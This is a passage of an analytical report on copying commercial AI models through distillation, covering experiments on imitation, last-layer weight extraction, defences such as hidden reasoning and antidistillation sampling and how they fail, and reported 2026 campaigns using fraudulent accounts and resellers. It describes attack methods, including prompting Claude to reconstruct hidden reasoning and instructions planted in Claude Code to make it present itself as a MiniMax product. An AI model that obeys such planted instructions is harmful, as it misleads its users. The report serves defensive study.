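This also makes the survey ratings less reassuring, because managers who can't tell when a rival has copied their process will tend to overrate secrecy. The sample may add to the bias. Richard Gilbert, who also commented on the 1983 survey, observed that it had no answers from firms that had failed, so it would have missed any company that lost its secret and then went out of business.

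### How far an AI platform resembles a factory

Training methods are the part of an AI platform most like a factory process, because customers never see them. The surveys suggest that secrecy gives such methods moderate protection, and that capable rivals will usually develop something equivalent anyway.

The surveys apply less well to the trained model. It produces the answers that customers buy, much as a plant produces solvent, but a solvent buyer can't control how the plant runs. A customer of a general AI model can choose the input, observe the output, change the input slightly and try again, and a program can do this millions of times. None of the managers surveyed had to protect a process from customers who could experiment on it like that, so their ratings probably overstate how well secrecy protects a model that customers can query freely. The ratings may be a better guide for a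 narrow application such as transcription. On the other hand, an AI developer's customers never hold the model, so they can't take it apart as a manufacturer's customers could take apart a machine.

Managers estimated that duplicating a major innovation would take one to three years, which would be ample time for Kantrowitz's hoarding lab. But that estimate comes from industries where a rival often had to build a plant before it could sell anything. An AI company could move much faster if it already had enough computers, but might not if it had to obtain them first.

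The surveys are also less reassuring for a start-up than for a large lab. Levin and colleagues sampled only companies with publicly traded securities, whose managers considered sales and service the best protection for a new product, well ahead of secrecy. A start-up in Conjecture's position would have to rely more on secrecy and any head start it had.

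## Experiments on copying a model from its answers

Researchers have directly measured how much a copyist learns by querying an AI model, which the surveys cannot show. They train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They then compare the student's test scores with the teacher's and with its own scores before that training.

### How distillation works

A copyist usually starts by downloading an open-weight model, called the base model, that its developer has already trained on a vast amount of text. Distillation then takes five steps.

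1. The copyist chooses prompts, which determine which of the teacher's skills the student will see.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning traces that the seller shows.
3. It filters the results, for example by dropping garbled answers and questions that the student can already solve.
4. It trains the student to reproduce what is left. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average of −log P(y | x), where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer and P is the probability that the student gives to that answer.
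5. It often continues with reinforcement learning. The student attempts many problems that a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Filtering takes judgement, because a small student learns little from reasoning far beyond its ability. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with 32 billion weights and a student with 1.5 billion. Ordinary distillation raised the student's average on five maths tests from 15.5% to 29.0%. The researchers then had the teacher write up to 16 versions of each stretch of reasoning and kept the one the student gave the highest probability. That raised the average to 34.9%, less than half the teacher's 73.9%. The method requires control over the teacher while it is reasoning, which a company that sells finished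 answers does not give its customers.

The student learns how the teacher behaves on the chosen prompts and on similar ones. Answers to maths problems reveal little about how the teacher drafts contracts, and an ability that nobody asks about stays hidden. The answers also don't show how the developer trained the teacher.

### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested these claims by training models with 1.5B, 7B and 13B weights. The training data was nearly 90,000 conversations and answers that people had already posted online, so the researchers did not need to query ChatGPT to collect it.

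Crowd workers who did not know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than their base models, and more training data did not help. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13B student fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

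The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The student's answers also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT's, and crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed the mistakes in them.

Gudibande and colleagues explained this by saying that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training on huge amounts of text, and that a little further training helps it use that knowledge but adds hardly any. Training a student model to state facts it never learned may even teach it to guess. Using a larger base model improved the students' scores much more than adding ChatGPT answers did.

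Copying one skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained student models on those alone. The 13B student's score rose from 20% to 27%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that a company with a base model much stronger than anyone else's is fairly safe from imitation, while a company that adds private training data to an off-the-shelf model is more exposed. Many start-ups that sell AI applications use the second approach.

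These results are better evidence about distillation in 2023 than about distillation in general, because the students were small, their base models were weak by later standards, and the researchers did not follow the imitation with reinforcement learning.

### What answers reveal about the platform

A student model can match a teacher's scores on some task without resembling it internally. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind of copying, which aims at accuracy, from copying that aims at fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every input. They asked whether a customer could recover a commercial model's actual weights.

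Their method used the model's last layer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the last layer turns h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand. Because all the scores come from those h numbers, the lists of scores for different prompts can vary in only h independent ways. Someone who collects more than h lists can work out h by counting the lists that aren't combinations of earlier ones. The same lists also give the layer's weights, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes them.

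Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in queries. They found that the hidden dimension, h, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI had never confirmed. They also found h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI confirmed the values. They estimated that recovering the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do it, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI had approved the research in advance. Afterward, both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive.

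This was the first time anyone had extracted precise weights from a deployed language model of this type, but the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. They also saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it, because the calculations there are not linear. A rival can't run the model with only one layer, so the experiment supports the view that selling answers keeps the weights safe, as long as the seller is careful about what else its API returns.

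Training data may be less secure. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose developers had published the data from the later stages of training, which teach skills such as following instructions and solving maths problems. The models often produced text almost identical in meaning to examples from that data. The usual check, which compares strings of characters, missed at least nine-tenths of these matches.

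The researchers collected about 930,000 examples from the model OLMo 2 and used them to train a 7B base model. Compared with a model trained on the original data, it scored the same on a broad test of knowledge (61%), better on school maths (78% against 74%) and worse at following instructions (50% against 66%). The method does not apply directly to closed models because it relies on control over the input format, which their sellers don't normally allow. But if closed models also repeat their training examples, a company that distils one is partly training on the developer's private data.

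Many sellers responded to the risk that Carlini and colleagues had demonstrated by restricting the scores that customers can see. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much this hides. Suppose an API shows scores for only the K likeliest tokens in a vocabulary of V. Let τ be the lowest score shown, and let Z be the sum of e^score over the tokens shown. No hidden token can score above τ, so the hidden tokens could together hold any share of the probability from zero up to:

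U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

For a model with about 152,000 tokens and an API that showed the top 20, U averaged 0.91. This means a copyist could not rule out that the hidden tokens held 91% of the probability, when they held about 18%. An API that reports probabilities instead of raw scores leaves less doubt, because the copyist can find the hidden tokens' total probability by subtracting the visible probabilities from one.

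Nie and colleagues then tested whether this uncertainty protects a skill. They trained a 0.6B model on school maths problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and tried to transfer the improvement to a student, a copy of the untrained model. The student gained 12% of the improvement with the top scores for each maths prompt, 56% with every token's score, and 96% with 2,000 ordinary written solutions and no scores. The difference was smaller for programming, where the student gained 46%, 44% and 100% respectively.

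The student and teacher began as the same model, which makes copying unusually easy, so 96% is probably near the upper limit. Still, hiding scores did little to stop the student from copying the skill while the teacher kept writing out its solutions. A seller can remove scores from its API without most customers noticing, but it still has to provide the answers.

### A thousand reasoning traces

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that did much better at maths and science because it wrote a long reasoning trace before answering. OpenAI did not publish the method. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking worked in a similar way, but its API returned the traces.

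Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, sent Gemini 59,029 questions from 16 sources and saved its reasoning traces. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models (open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba) could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 fields, favouring those with long traces. They then trained a 32B Qwen model on these examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $21 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. This excludes the cost of querying Gemini, the researchers' time and the far larger sum that Alibaba had spent on the base model.

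The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Of the 30 problems, the base model solved 8, the student model solved 15 and Gemini solved 18. The student model solved 17 when the researchers made it keep reasoning each time it would have stopped. On 198 PhD-level science questions, distillation raised the model's score from 49.0% to 56.6%, well below o1's 77.3%.

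The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Compared with the chosen 1,000, a random 1,000 gave much worse results and all 59,000 gave little improvement. Only 54% of the chosen traces reached the right answer, but the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning.

Training on 1,000 traces achieved much more than training on nearly 90,000 conversations had two years earlier. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) attributes the s1 result to a reasoning ability already latent in the base model. That fits Gudibande and colleagues' account, in which extra training mostly helps a model use what it has. The 2023 students lacked the facts needed for the tests, whereas the Qwen model scored 84% on a set of competition maths problems before it was trained on any of Gemini's traces.

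If this explanation is right, the same traces should help a weak base model much less. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports this pattern for students trained on the s1 examples. Of the 30 AIME problems, the 1.5B and 3B students each solved 2, the 7B student 3, the 14B student 7 and the 32B student 11. Muennighoff and colleagues' 32B student solved four more with the same examples and base model, so small differences on this test mean little.

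Training on many more traces can partly make up for a student's small size. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* reports that the 1.5B version solved 12 of the 30 problems, compared with 2 for the student trained on 1,000 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports AIME scores of 72.6% for the 32B version and 79.8% for R1 itself. DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its full traces, so these results show what distillation can do when nobody is trying to prevent it.

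| Experiment | Student | Teacher's answers | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, general conversation | 13B | About 87,000 | Factual questions | 20% | 15% | 31% | None |
| Gudibande and colleagues, one skill | 13B | 6,000 | Factual questions | 20% | 27% | 31% | 64% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 32B | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 27% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
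| He and colleagues | 1.5B | About 11,500 | Five maths tests | 16% | 35% | 74% | 33% |
| Nie and colleagues | 0.6B | 2,000 | School maths | 4% | 43% | 45% | 96% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32B model by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored lower than the distilled 32B model on every test. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that in almost every case they tried, reinforcement learning beat distillation, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The strength of the teacher may explain the difference. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, has 671B weights, whereas Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14B teacher that had been trained on the same questions as the students. Copying probably helps most when the teacher is much stronger than the student, which is also when the teacher's developer has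 most to lose.

Student models can acquire some of these skills without a teacher. Base models released since late 2024 may have been trained on other models' traces from the internet, so it is hard to tell whether they copied a skill or developed it independently. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7B model that Alibaba had released the month before o1. The model developed long reasoning strategies on its own and scored 22.3% on the AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* describes distillation as economical and effective, but says that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

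### Errors over long tasks

These tests use short problems with a single answer. Companies increasingly sell agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. Imitation may work less well for agents.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that a student imitating a teacher is more likely to go wrong on longer tasks and has trouble recovering. Suppose that at each step the student has an independent probability ε of departing from what the teacher would do. The chance of at least one such error over T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 1%, about 37% of 100-step runs and fewer than 1% of 500-step runs are free of errors. After an error, the student is in a situation the teacher never encountered, so it has no example to follow. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning has learned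 to recover from its own mistakes by practising on them, but an imitator sees few of those recoveries.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound for this problem in 2010. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations that the teacher encounters, then over T steps it takes, on average, at most εT² more wrong steps than the teacher. One factor of T comes from the fact that an error can happen at any step, and the other from the fact that a single error can lead to mistakes at all the later steps. With ε at 0.1% and T at 100, the bound is 10 wrong steps. If errors never led to further errors, it would be 0.1.

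In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon presented a better method, in which the imitator attempts the task, the teacher shows what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the imitator trains on those corrections. If the teacher could always recover from a mistake with a loss of at most u points, the imitator's extra loss is roughly uεT. With u at 5, that is 0.5 wrong steps in the example.

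The εT² bound describes the worst case, and real students may do much better. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that the usual way of training language models can avoid this growth with task length under some conditions. One condition is that the total reward doesn't grow with the length of the task, as when a program either works or doesn't. Many mistakes are also easy to notice. For example, a program that fails to run produces an error message. Reasoning traces also contain some examples of recovering from mistakes. In one from Muennighoff and colleagues, the student counts two r's in "raspberry", rereads the question and corrects its answer to three.

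Reinforcement learning after distillation is a more general answer, because the student then practises in situations it got itself into. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation prepares a student for this. It raised the chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem would succeed, even where it raised single-attempt accuracy less than reinforcement learning did. For example, if a student makes 16 attempts at each problem and each has a 0.1% chance of success, it will have a success to learn from on only 1.6% of problems. If copying raises the chance per attempt to 5%, it will have one on 56% of them.

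Someone copying a model can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, as some real campaigns reportedly have done. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes, much as in the 2011 method, though it takes more queries.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is expensive, however, because it needs realistic practice tasks, reliable ways to check the results and enough computing power for thousands of long attempts. A copyist can't get the tasks or the computers from the teacher's answers, so a developer keeps some advantage by withholding the rest of its platform. None of the distillation experiments here measured how large that advantage is on long tasks. Taboga does not consider the argument decisive, because a copied model can come close to the teacher on benchmarks even if it recovers badly from errors. Buyers who compare only benchmark scores may not notice the difference.

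### Defences and their tests

Sellers can try to make their models' answers less useful for training while keeping them useful to customers. Most commonly, they hide the reasoning trace and show only a summary, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This makes copying harder without changing the final answer, but it works less well if another developer shows its traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version of s1 replaced Gemini's traces with those of DeepSeek-R1.

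Javaheri and colleagues tested whether summaries protect a teacher model's reasoning from being copied. They used an open teacher so they could train one 3B student on its full traces and another on material derived from summaries. After distillation alone, the student trained from summaries did worse. After reinforcement learning, the two did about equally well on the harder maths tests, and both did better than a student that had skipped distillation. Training from summaries sometimes caused the student to forget more of its easier school maths.

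The researchers then repeated the test with the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they compared the results with students trained on full traces and again found little difference after reinforcement learning. They had no full traces for Gemini. They reported their findings to the three companies, which approved publication.

The student models had no more than 3 billion weights, all the tests were in maths, and the teachers were not the companies' best models. A summary of a short maths solution may keep most of the useful steps, but a summary of a day's programming might leave out much more. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for relying on summaries to prevent copying, because a summary that helps a customer follow the reasoning also helps a student model learn it.

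Other defences alter the answers. In antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, the teacher favours tokens that should make a student trained on them perform worse. It uses a stand-in student to estimate which tokens will do this. A stronger setting harms the student more but also makes the teacher less accurate for everyone. At one setting, the teacher lost about 20% of its accuracy and the student about 40%.

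Javaheri and colleagues trained a 0.5B student on answers that this method had altered. The three strengths they tested reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three hurt the student's performance at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one that had not been trained on the teacher's answers. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, which also made the teacher useless to customers. Even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a company with competitors.

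Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that such results mean little unless researchers state their assumptions about the copyist. They propose specifying the query budget (how many requests the copyist can send), the data budget (how many different prompts it has) and the interface profile (what the API lets it control and see). Most earlier tests assumed the copyist sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back.

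To show how much this matters, they retested antidistillation sampling with a 7B teacher, a 3B student and 5,231 maths questions. Cleaning up the collected answers before training was alone enough to restore much of the accuracy the defence had taken away. When the copyist could send twice as many queries as it had questions, the defence had almost no effect at the three weakest of its five settings. Sellers also differ in how much control they give customers over the form of an answer. One such control, which Anthropic has removed from its recent models, let students recover almost all the lost accuracy at all five settings if the copyist could also send more queries.

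Libon and colleagues suggest allowing the copyist at least as many queries as an honest customer would need. A defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces customers to ask some questions again. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on every question, a customer needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per correct answer, so a copyist with 5,231 questions should get about 7,500 queries. The real number would be higher, because hard questions take many more attempts. When Libon and colleagues calculated a budget this way, the stronger settings also lost nearly all their effect. A stronger defence makes honest customers repeat more questions, so a copyist can send more queries without looking unusual.

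Limiting queries directly is hard, because the successful experiments did not need many. Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 answers and trained their model on 1,000 of them. A copyist could reduce the number of queries by doing some of the selection before querying the teacher, for example by dropping questions that its base model already solves. If a seller allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, one account could collect 59,000 answers in about two months, and 100 accounts could do it in less than a day. Those 100 accounts would need eight days to collect 800,000 answers, the number that DeepSeek used. A much lower limit would drive away large customers.

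A seller could instead look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. Javaheri and colleagues consider this more promising than altering single answers, since a request from a copyist can look just like one from a researcher. But copyists spread their queries over many accounts, and existing systems seem to detect most copying campaigns only afterwards. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling customers' queries to find such patterns creates privacy risks.

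Refusing to answer questions on a subject is a stronger defence, because it leaves the copyist with no answers to train on. Anthropic does this with cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5. But it also denies help to honest customers who need it on the same subject, so a seller can't use it to protect the skills that customers are paying for.

### How much a narrow application reveals

Selling an application that does only one job works like refusing to answer questions about anything else. This should protect most of the platform's abilities, but it does little to protect the application itself. A competitor could send recordings to a transcription service and get back transcripts, giving it the pairs of audio and text it needs to train its own service.

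Gudibande and colleagues copied a model most successfully when they concentrated on one task, as in their 6,000-question experiment. A narrow product may therefore be easier to match than a general assistant. A copyist also needs fewer queries to collect examples of one task, and can check the copy's quality more easily.

There is some evidence that prompts on one subject reveal little about a model's skills in another. Nie and colleagues trained a student model on the teacher's full scores for encyclopaedia text, and the student gained 15% of the teacher's improvement in maths, compared with 56% when the prompts were maths problems. A student trained on the same encyclopaedia text without the teacher gained 8%. However, a cruder method that used only the top scores reached 28%, so unrelated prompts can reveal something. Written answers on unrelated subjects might reveal more or less than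 scores do.

The protection also depends on what the application accepts and returns. A customer-service assistant that will answer any question reveals nearly as much about the underlying model as a general chatbot does. A coding agent does one kind of work, but that work includes planning, using tools and correcting errors, which are useful in other tasks. A transcription service that returns only the words in a recording reveals far less.

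None of these experiments compared what copyists could learn from the same model through a narrow application and through a general API. Drawing on the framework from Libon and colleagues, researchers could give two copyists the same base model, computing power and query budget, but let one use only the application and the other the API. They would then test both resulting models on the application's own job and on skills the application never offered, before and after reinforcement learning.

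## Observed campaigns to copy commercial models

Companies that sell AI models say rivals are distilling their models on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. The 2026 accusations are more detailed, giving the numbers of queries and accounts and the names of the copied models.

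### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic published the fullest account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February 2026. It said that three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. In a June letter to the Senate, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that this campaign used almost 25,000 accounts and was the largest Anthropic knew of.

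| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

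DeepSeek is the best known of the first three companies but accounted for less than 1% of their exchanges. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths.

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, servers and metadata (technical details attached to each request). In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

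The copyists sought Claude's reasoning and judgments as well as its answers. DeepSeek showed Claude completed responses and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced them, which is a way to get around Claude's hidden reasoning trace. It also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, for use in reinforcement learning. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic added that copyists use a model to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for a student model.

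Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model mid-campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax therefore took about a day to notice that the product was worth copying, which is the first of Samuelson and Scotchmer's four stages.

A limit on queries per account would have done little to stop the Alibaba campaign. The campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and averaged 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 per account. A programmer who uses a coding agent all day may well send more than that. Presumably Anthropic closed some accounts early and others sent more than the average, but a limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped many paying customers.

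### OpenAI and the US government

OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee on 12 February that it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI said the employees reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and wrote code to collect outputs automatically. Mahmood's testimony to the same committee quoted OpenAI's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". OpenAI gave no total comparable to Anthropic's 16 million.

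The White House made the same accusation in April, in a memorandum on what it called industrial-scale campaigns to copy commercial models, based mainly in China. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

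They also made a much stronger claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI rather than a supplement to it, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows how much effort the companies put into copying, but copying could take a lot of effort and still contribute only part of their results.

The agencies recommended that American AI companies look for suspicious prompts, accounts and usage, share what they find with cloud platforms and resellers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altering answers looks like a weak defense. Javaheri and colleagues found that student models trained on altered answers mostly recovered after reinforcement learning, and the advisory itself describes copiers who test answer quality to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers who looked suspicious would also get worse answers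 without knowing why.

### The resale market

A Chinese company that cannot open an account with an American developer can buy access from an intermediary. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes these intermediaries and how much each can see.

Cloud companies such as Amazon run other developers' models on their own servers and sell access to them. Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little of what people do with Claude there. Routing services such as OpenRouter give app developers a single connection to many models. These services send requests under their own credentials and spread them across several hosts, so no single host sees all of a copying campaign. Anyone can also run free routing software privately, so no outside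 company has records of who sent what.

The intermediaries that American officials complain about most, known as transfer stations, resell unauthorized access to American models. They sell mostly to Chinese customers who want the models for ordinary purposes such as coding and translation. CNAS found sellers on the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu, and the largest seller had made over 50,000 sales of Claude access. One operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its regular expenses. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copyists' requests with those of unrelated customers. The network opened a new account whenever Anthropic closed one.

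Intermediaries can disguise a customer's identity, location and pattern of use, but the prompt still has to reach the model. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Such a prompt looks innocent on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. A developer can see that pattern only if enough of them reach the same service.

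A copyist may not need to send any prompts, because some transfer stations can read the conversations that pass through them and could keep copies to sell. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying other people's conversations harder to stop than direct querying. The prompts would come from real customers doing real work, so the model's seller would have nothing unusual to detect.

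### Finished applications as a channel

Copyists used applications too, which is the advisory's most important evidence for a developer that plans to sell only applications. The agencies reported that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. A subscription usually gives access to a chatbot or coding agent for a fixed monthly fee, so someone who uses it to the limit can pay much less per answer than an API customer. The agencies therefore advised sellers to compare each subscription's usage with its cost, and to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit.

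They also listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among the sources that MiniMax distilled to improve its M2 model. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to a model hosted by Anthropic. It reads and edits the customer's files and runs commands, so the customer can record each action and its result. These recordings show long, many-step work, which Anthropic said most of the copyists wanted. Even if Anthropic hides the model's reasoning, it cannot hide these actions without making the product useless.

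The agencies said MiniMax planted instructions to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. They did not explain why, but one possible reason is that a student model trained on the outputs would then describe itself as MiniMax's own.

It is not known how much of the copying went through applications. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic had not said whether the exchanges in its February report came through the API, the chat app or Claude Code. Anthropic said that those copying its models most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups.

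Lambert also wrote that a developer that thought distillation an extreme risk could stop selling API access and offer its model only through its own products, though he doubted that any leading lab would do so soon. This would cut out cloud platforms and routing services, and a developer can more easily limit and monitor use of its own application. But the reports about Claude Code and shared subscriptions suggest that, at least for a general assistant or a coding agent, this restriction would make copying slower and more expensive without ending it. None of the published accusations concerns a narrow product such as a transcription service, so they provide little evidence about how well that kind of application protects a platform.

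MiniMax also used Claude Code for ordinary programming, including writing and analysing its own software. This is a separate problem from distillation. A rival that uses a coding agent to build its training systems may finish sooner, even though it learns nothing about how the agent's developer built its own. To prevent this, a developer has to refuse to sell the application to competitors and detect those that use someone else's account.

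### Dates that do not fit

Some of the advisory's details conflict with the public record. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 models came out.

| Models on the agencies' list | Released | Earliest DeepSeek version they could plausibly have helped train |
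|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini" | 2023 to 2024, if the last means GPT-4o mini | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, "GPT-4 Nano" | February to April 2025, if the last means GPT-4.1 nano | The updates of V3 in March and R1 in May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | Later versions of V3, from September 2025 |

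At most three of the 12 models on the list could have contributed to the January 2025 version of R1, and none of those three writes long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1 does, and Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, but o1 is not on the list. The list therefore gives little support to the claim that R1 got its reasoning ability from American models. The list fits DeepSeek's later models better, since the company kept updating V3 until December 2025, but in that case the campaign must have lasted well beyond mid-2025.

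The agencies' claim about cost has the same problem. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. But that figure is for training the original V3, and at least nine of the 12 models did not exist when DeepSeek trained that model. The figure does leave out other costs, such as earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged when publishing it.

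Other entries in the agencies' lists are similarly odd. They include Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax used to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out, so it could have helped only with a later update to M2. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

These may be drafting errors, perhaps from merging records about several versions of each model. They do not show that the campaigns were imaginary, since Anthropic and OpenAI made their accusations before the advisory appeared and based them on their own logs. But the mistakes are a reason to be cautious about the "critical core" claim as well, because outsiders can check release dates but not the evidence behind that claim.

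### Interests on every side

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both want the government to act. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it said that Chinese companies' fast progress, which looks like evidence that the restrictions have failed, depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was asking for government help although existing export controls did not cover distillation. However, the accusation also works against Anthropic's interests, because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and is telling investors that competitors can copy its product through fake accounts.

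The American companies defending ordinary distillation also have commercial interests at stake. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia published a letter in July in which it, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with taking data without authorization. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and in August Meta released an open-weight model that it had trained partly by distillation. Caixin Global also notes that the accusers have lobbied the government instead of suing, so no court has examined their logs.

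Many later reports repeat the same few disclosures. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by an American think tank that studies technological competition, gives totals of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, both from Anthropic's two announcements. SCSP calls these figures allegations that nobody has independently verified, and notes that the minimums for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. Just Security, a website on law and national security, treats the charges as established, but cites the disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

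Some evidence does not depend on the sellers. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) described a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patent applications by Chinese researchers. Reuters found that several institutions linked to the military had used the outputs of American models. Because the researchers described their own methods, this is good evidence that the practice exists in China, but much weaker evidence about the six companies in the advisory.

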